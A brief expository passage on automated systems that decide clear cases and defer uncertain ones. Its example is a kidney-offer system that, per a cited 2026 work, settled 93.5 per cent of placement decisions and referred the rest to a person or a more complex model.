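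Automated systems can also settle the clear cases and refer the rest. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system that helps decide whether to offer a kidney outside the usual waiting-list order because it might otherwise be wasted. The system acts only when uncertainty in its predictions couldn't change the preferred action. It settled 93.5 per cent of placement decisions and deferred the other 6.5 per cent to a person or a more complex model. Its criteria are medical. A moral version might have to defer far more often, and whoever received the deferred cases would still have to choose a patient.
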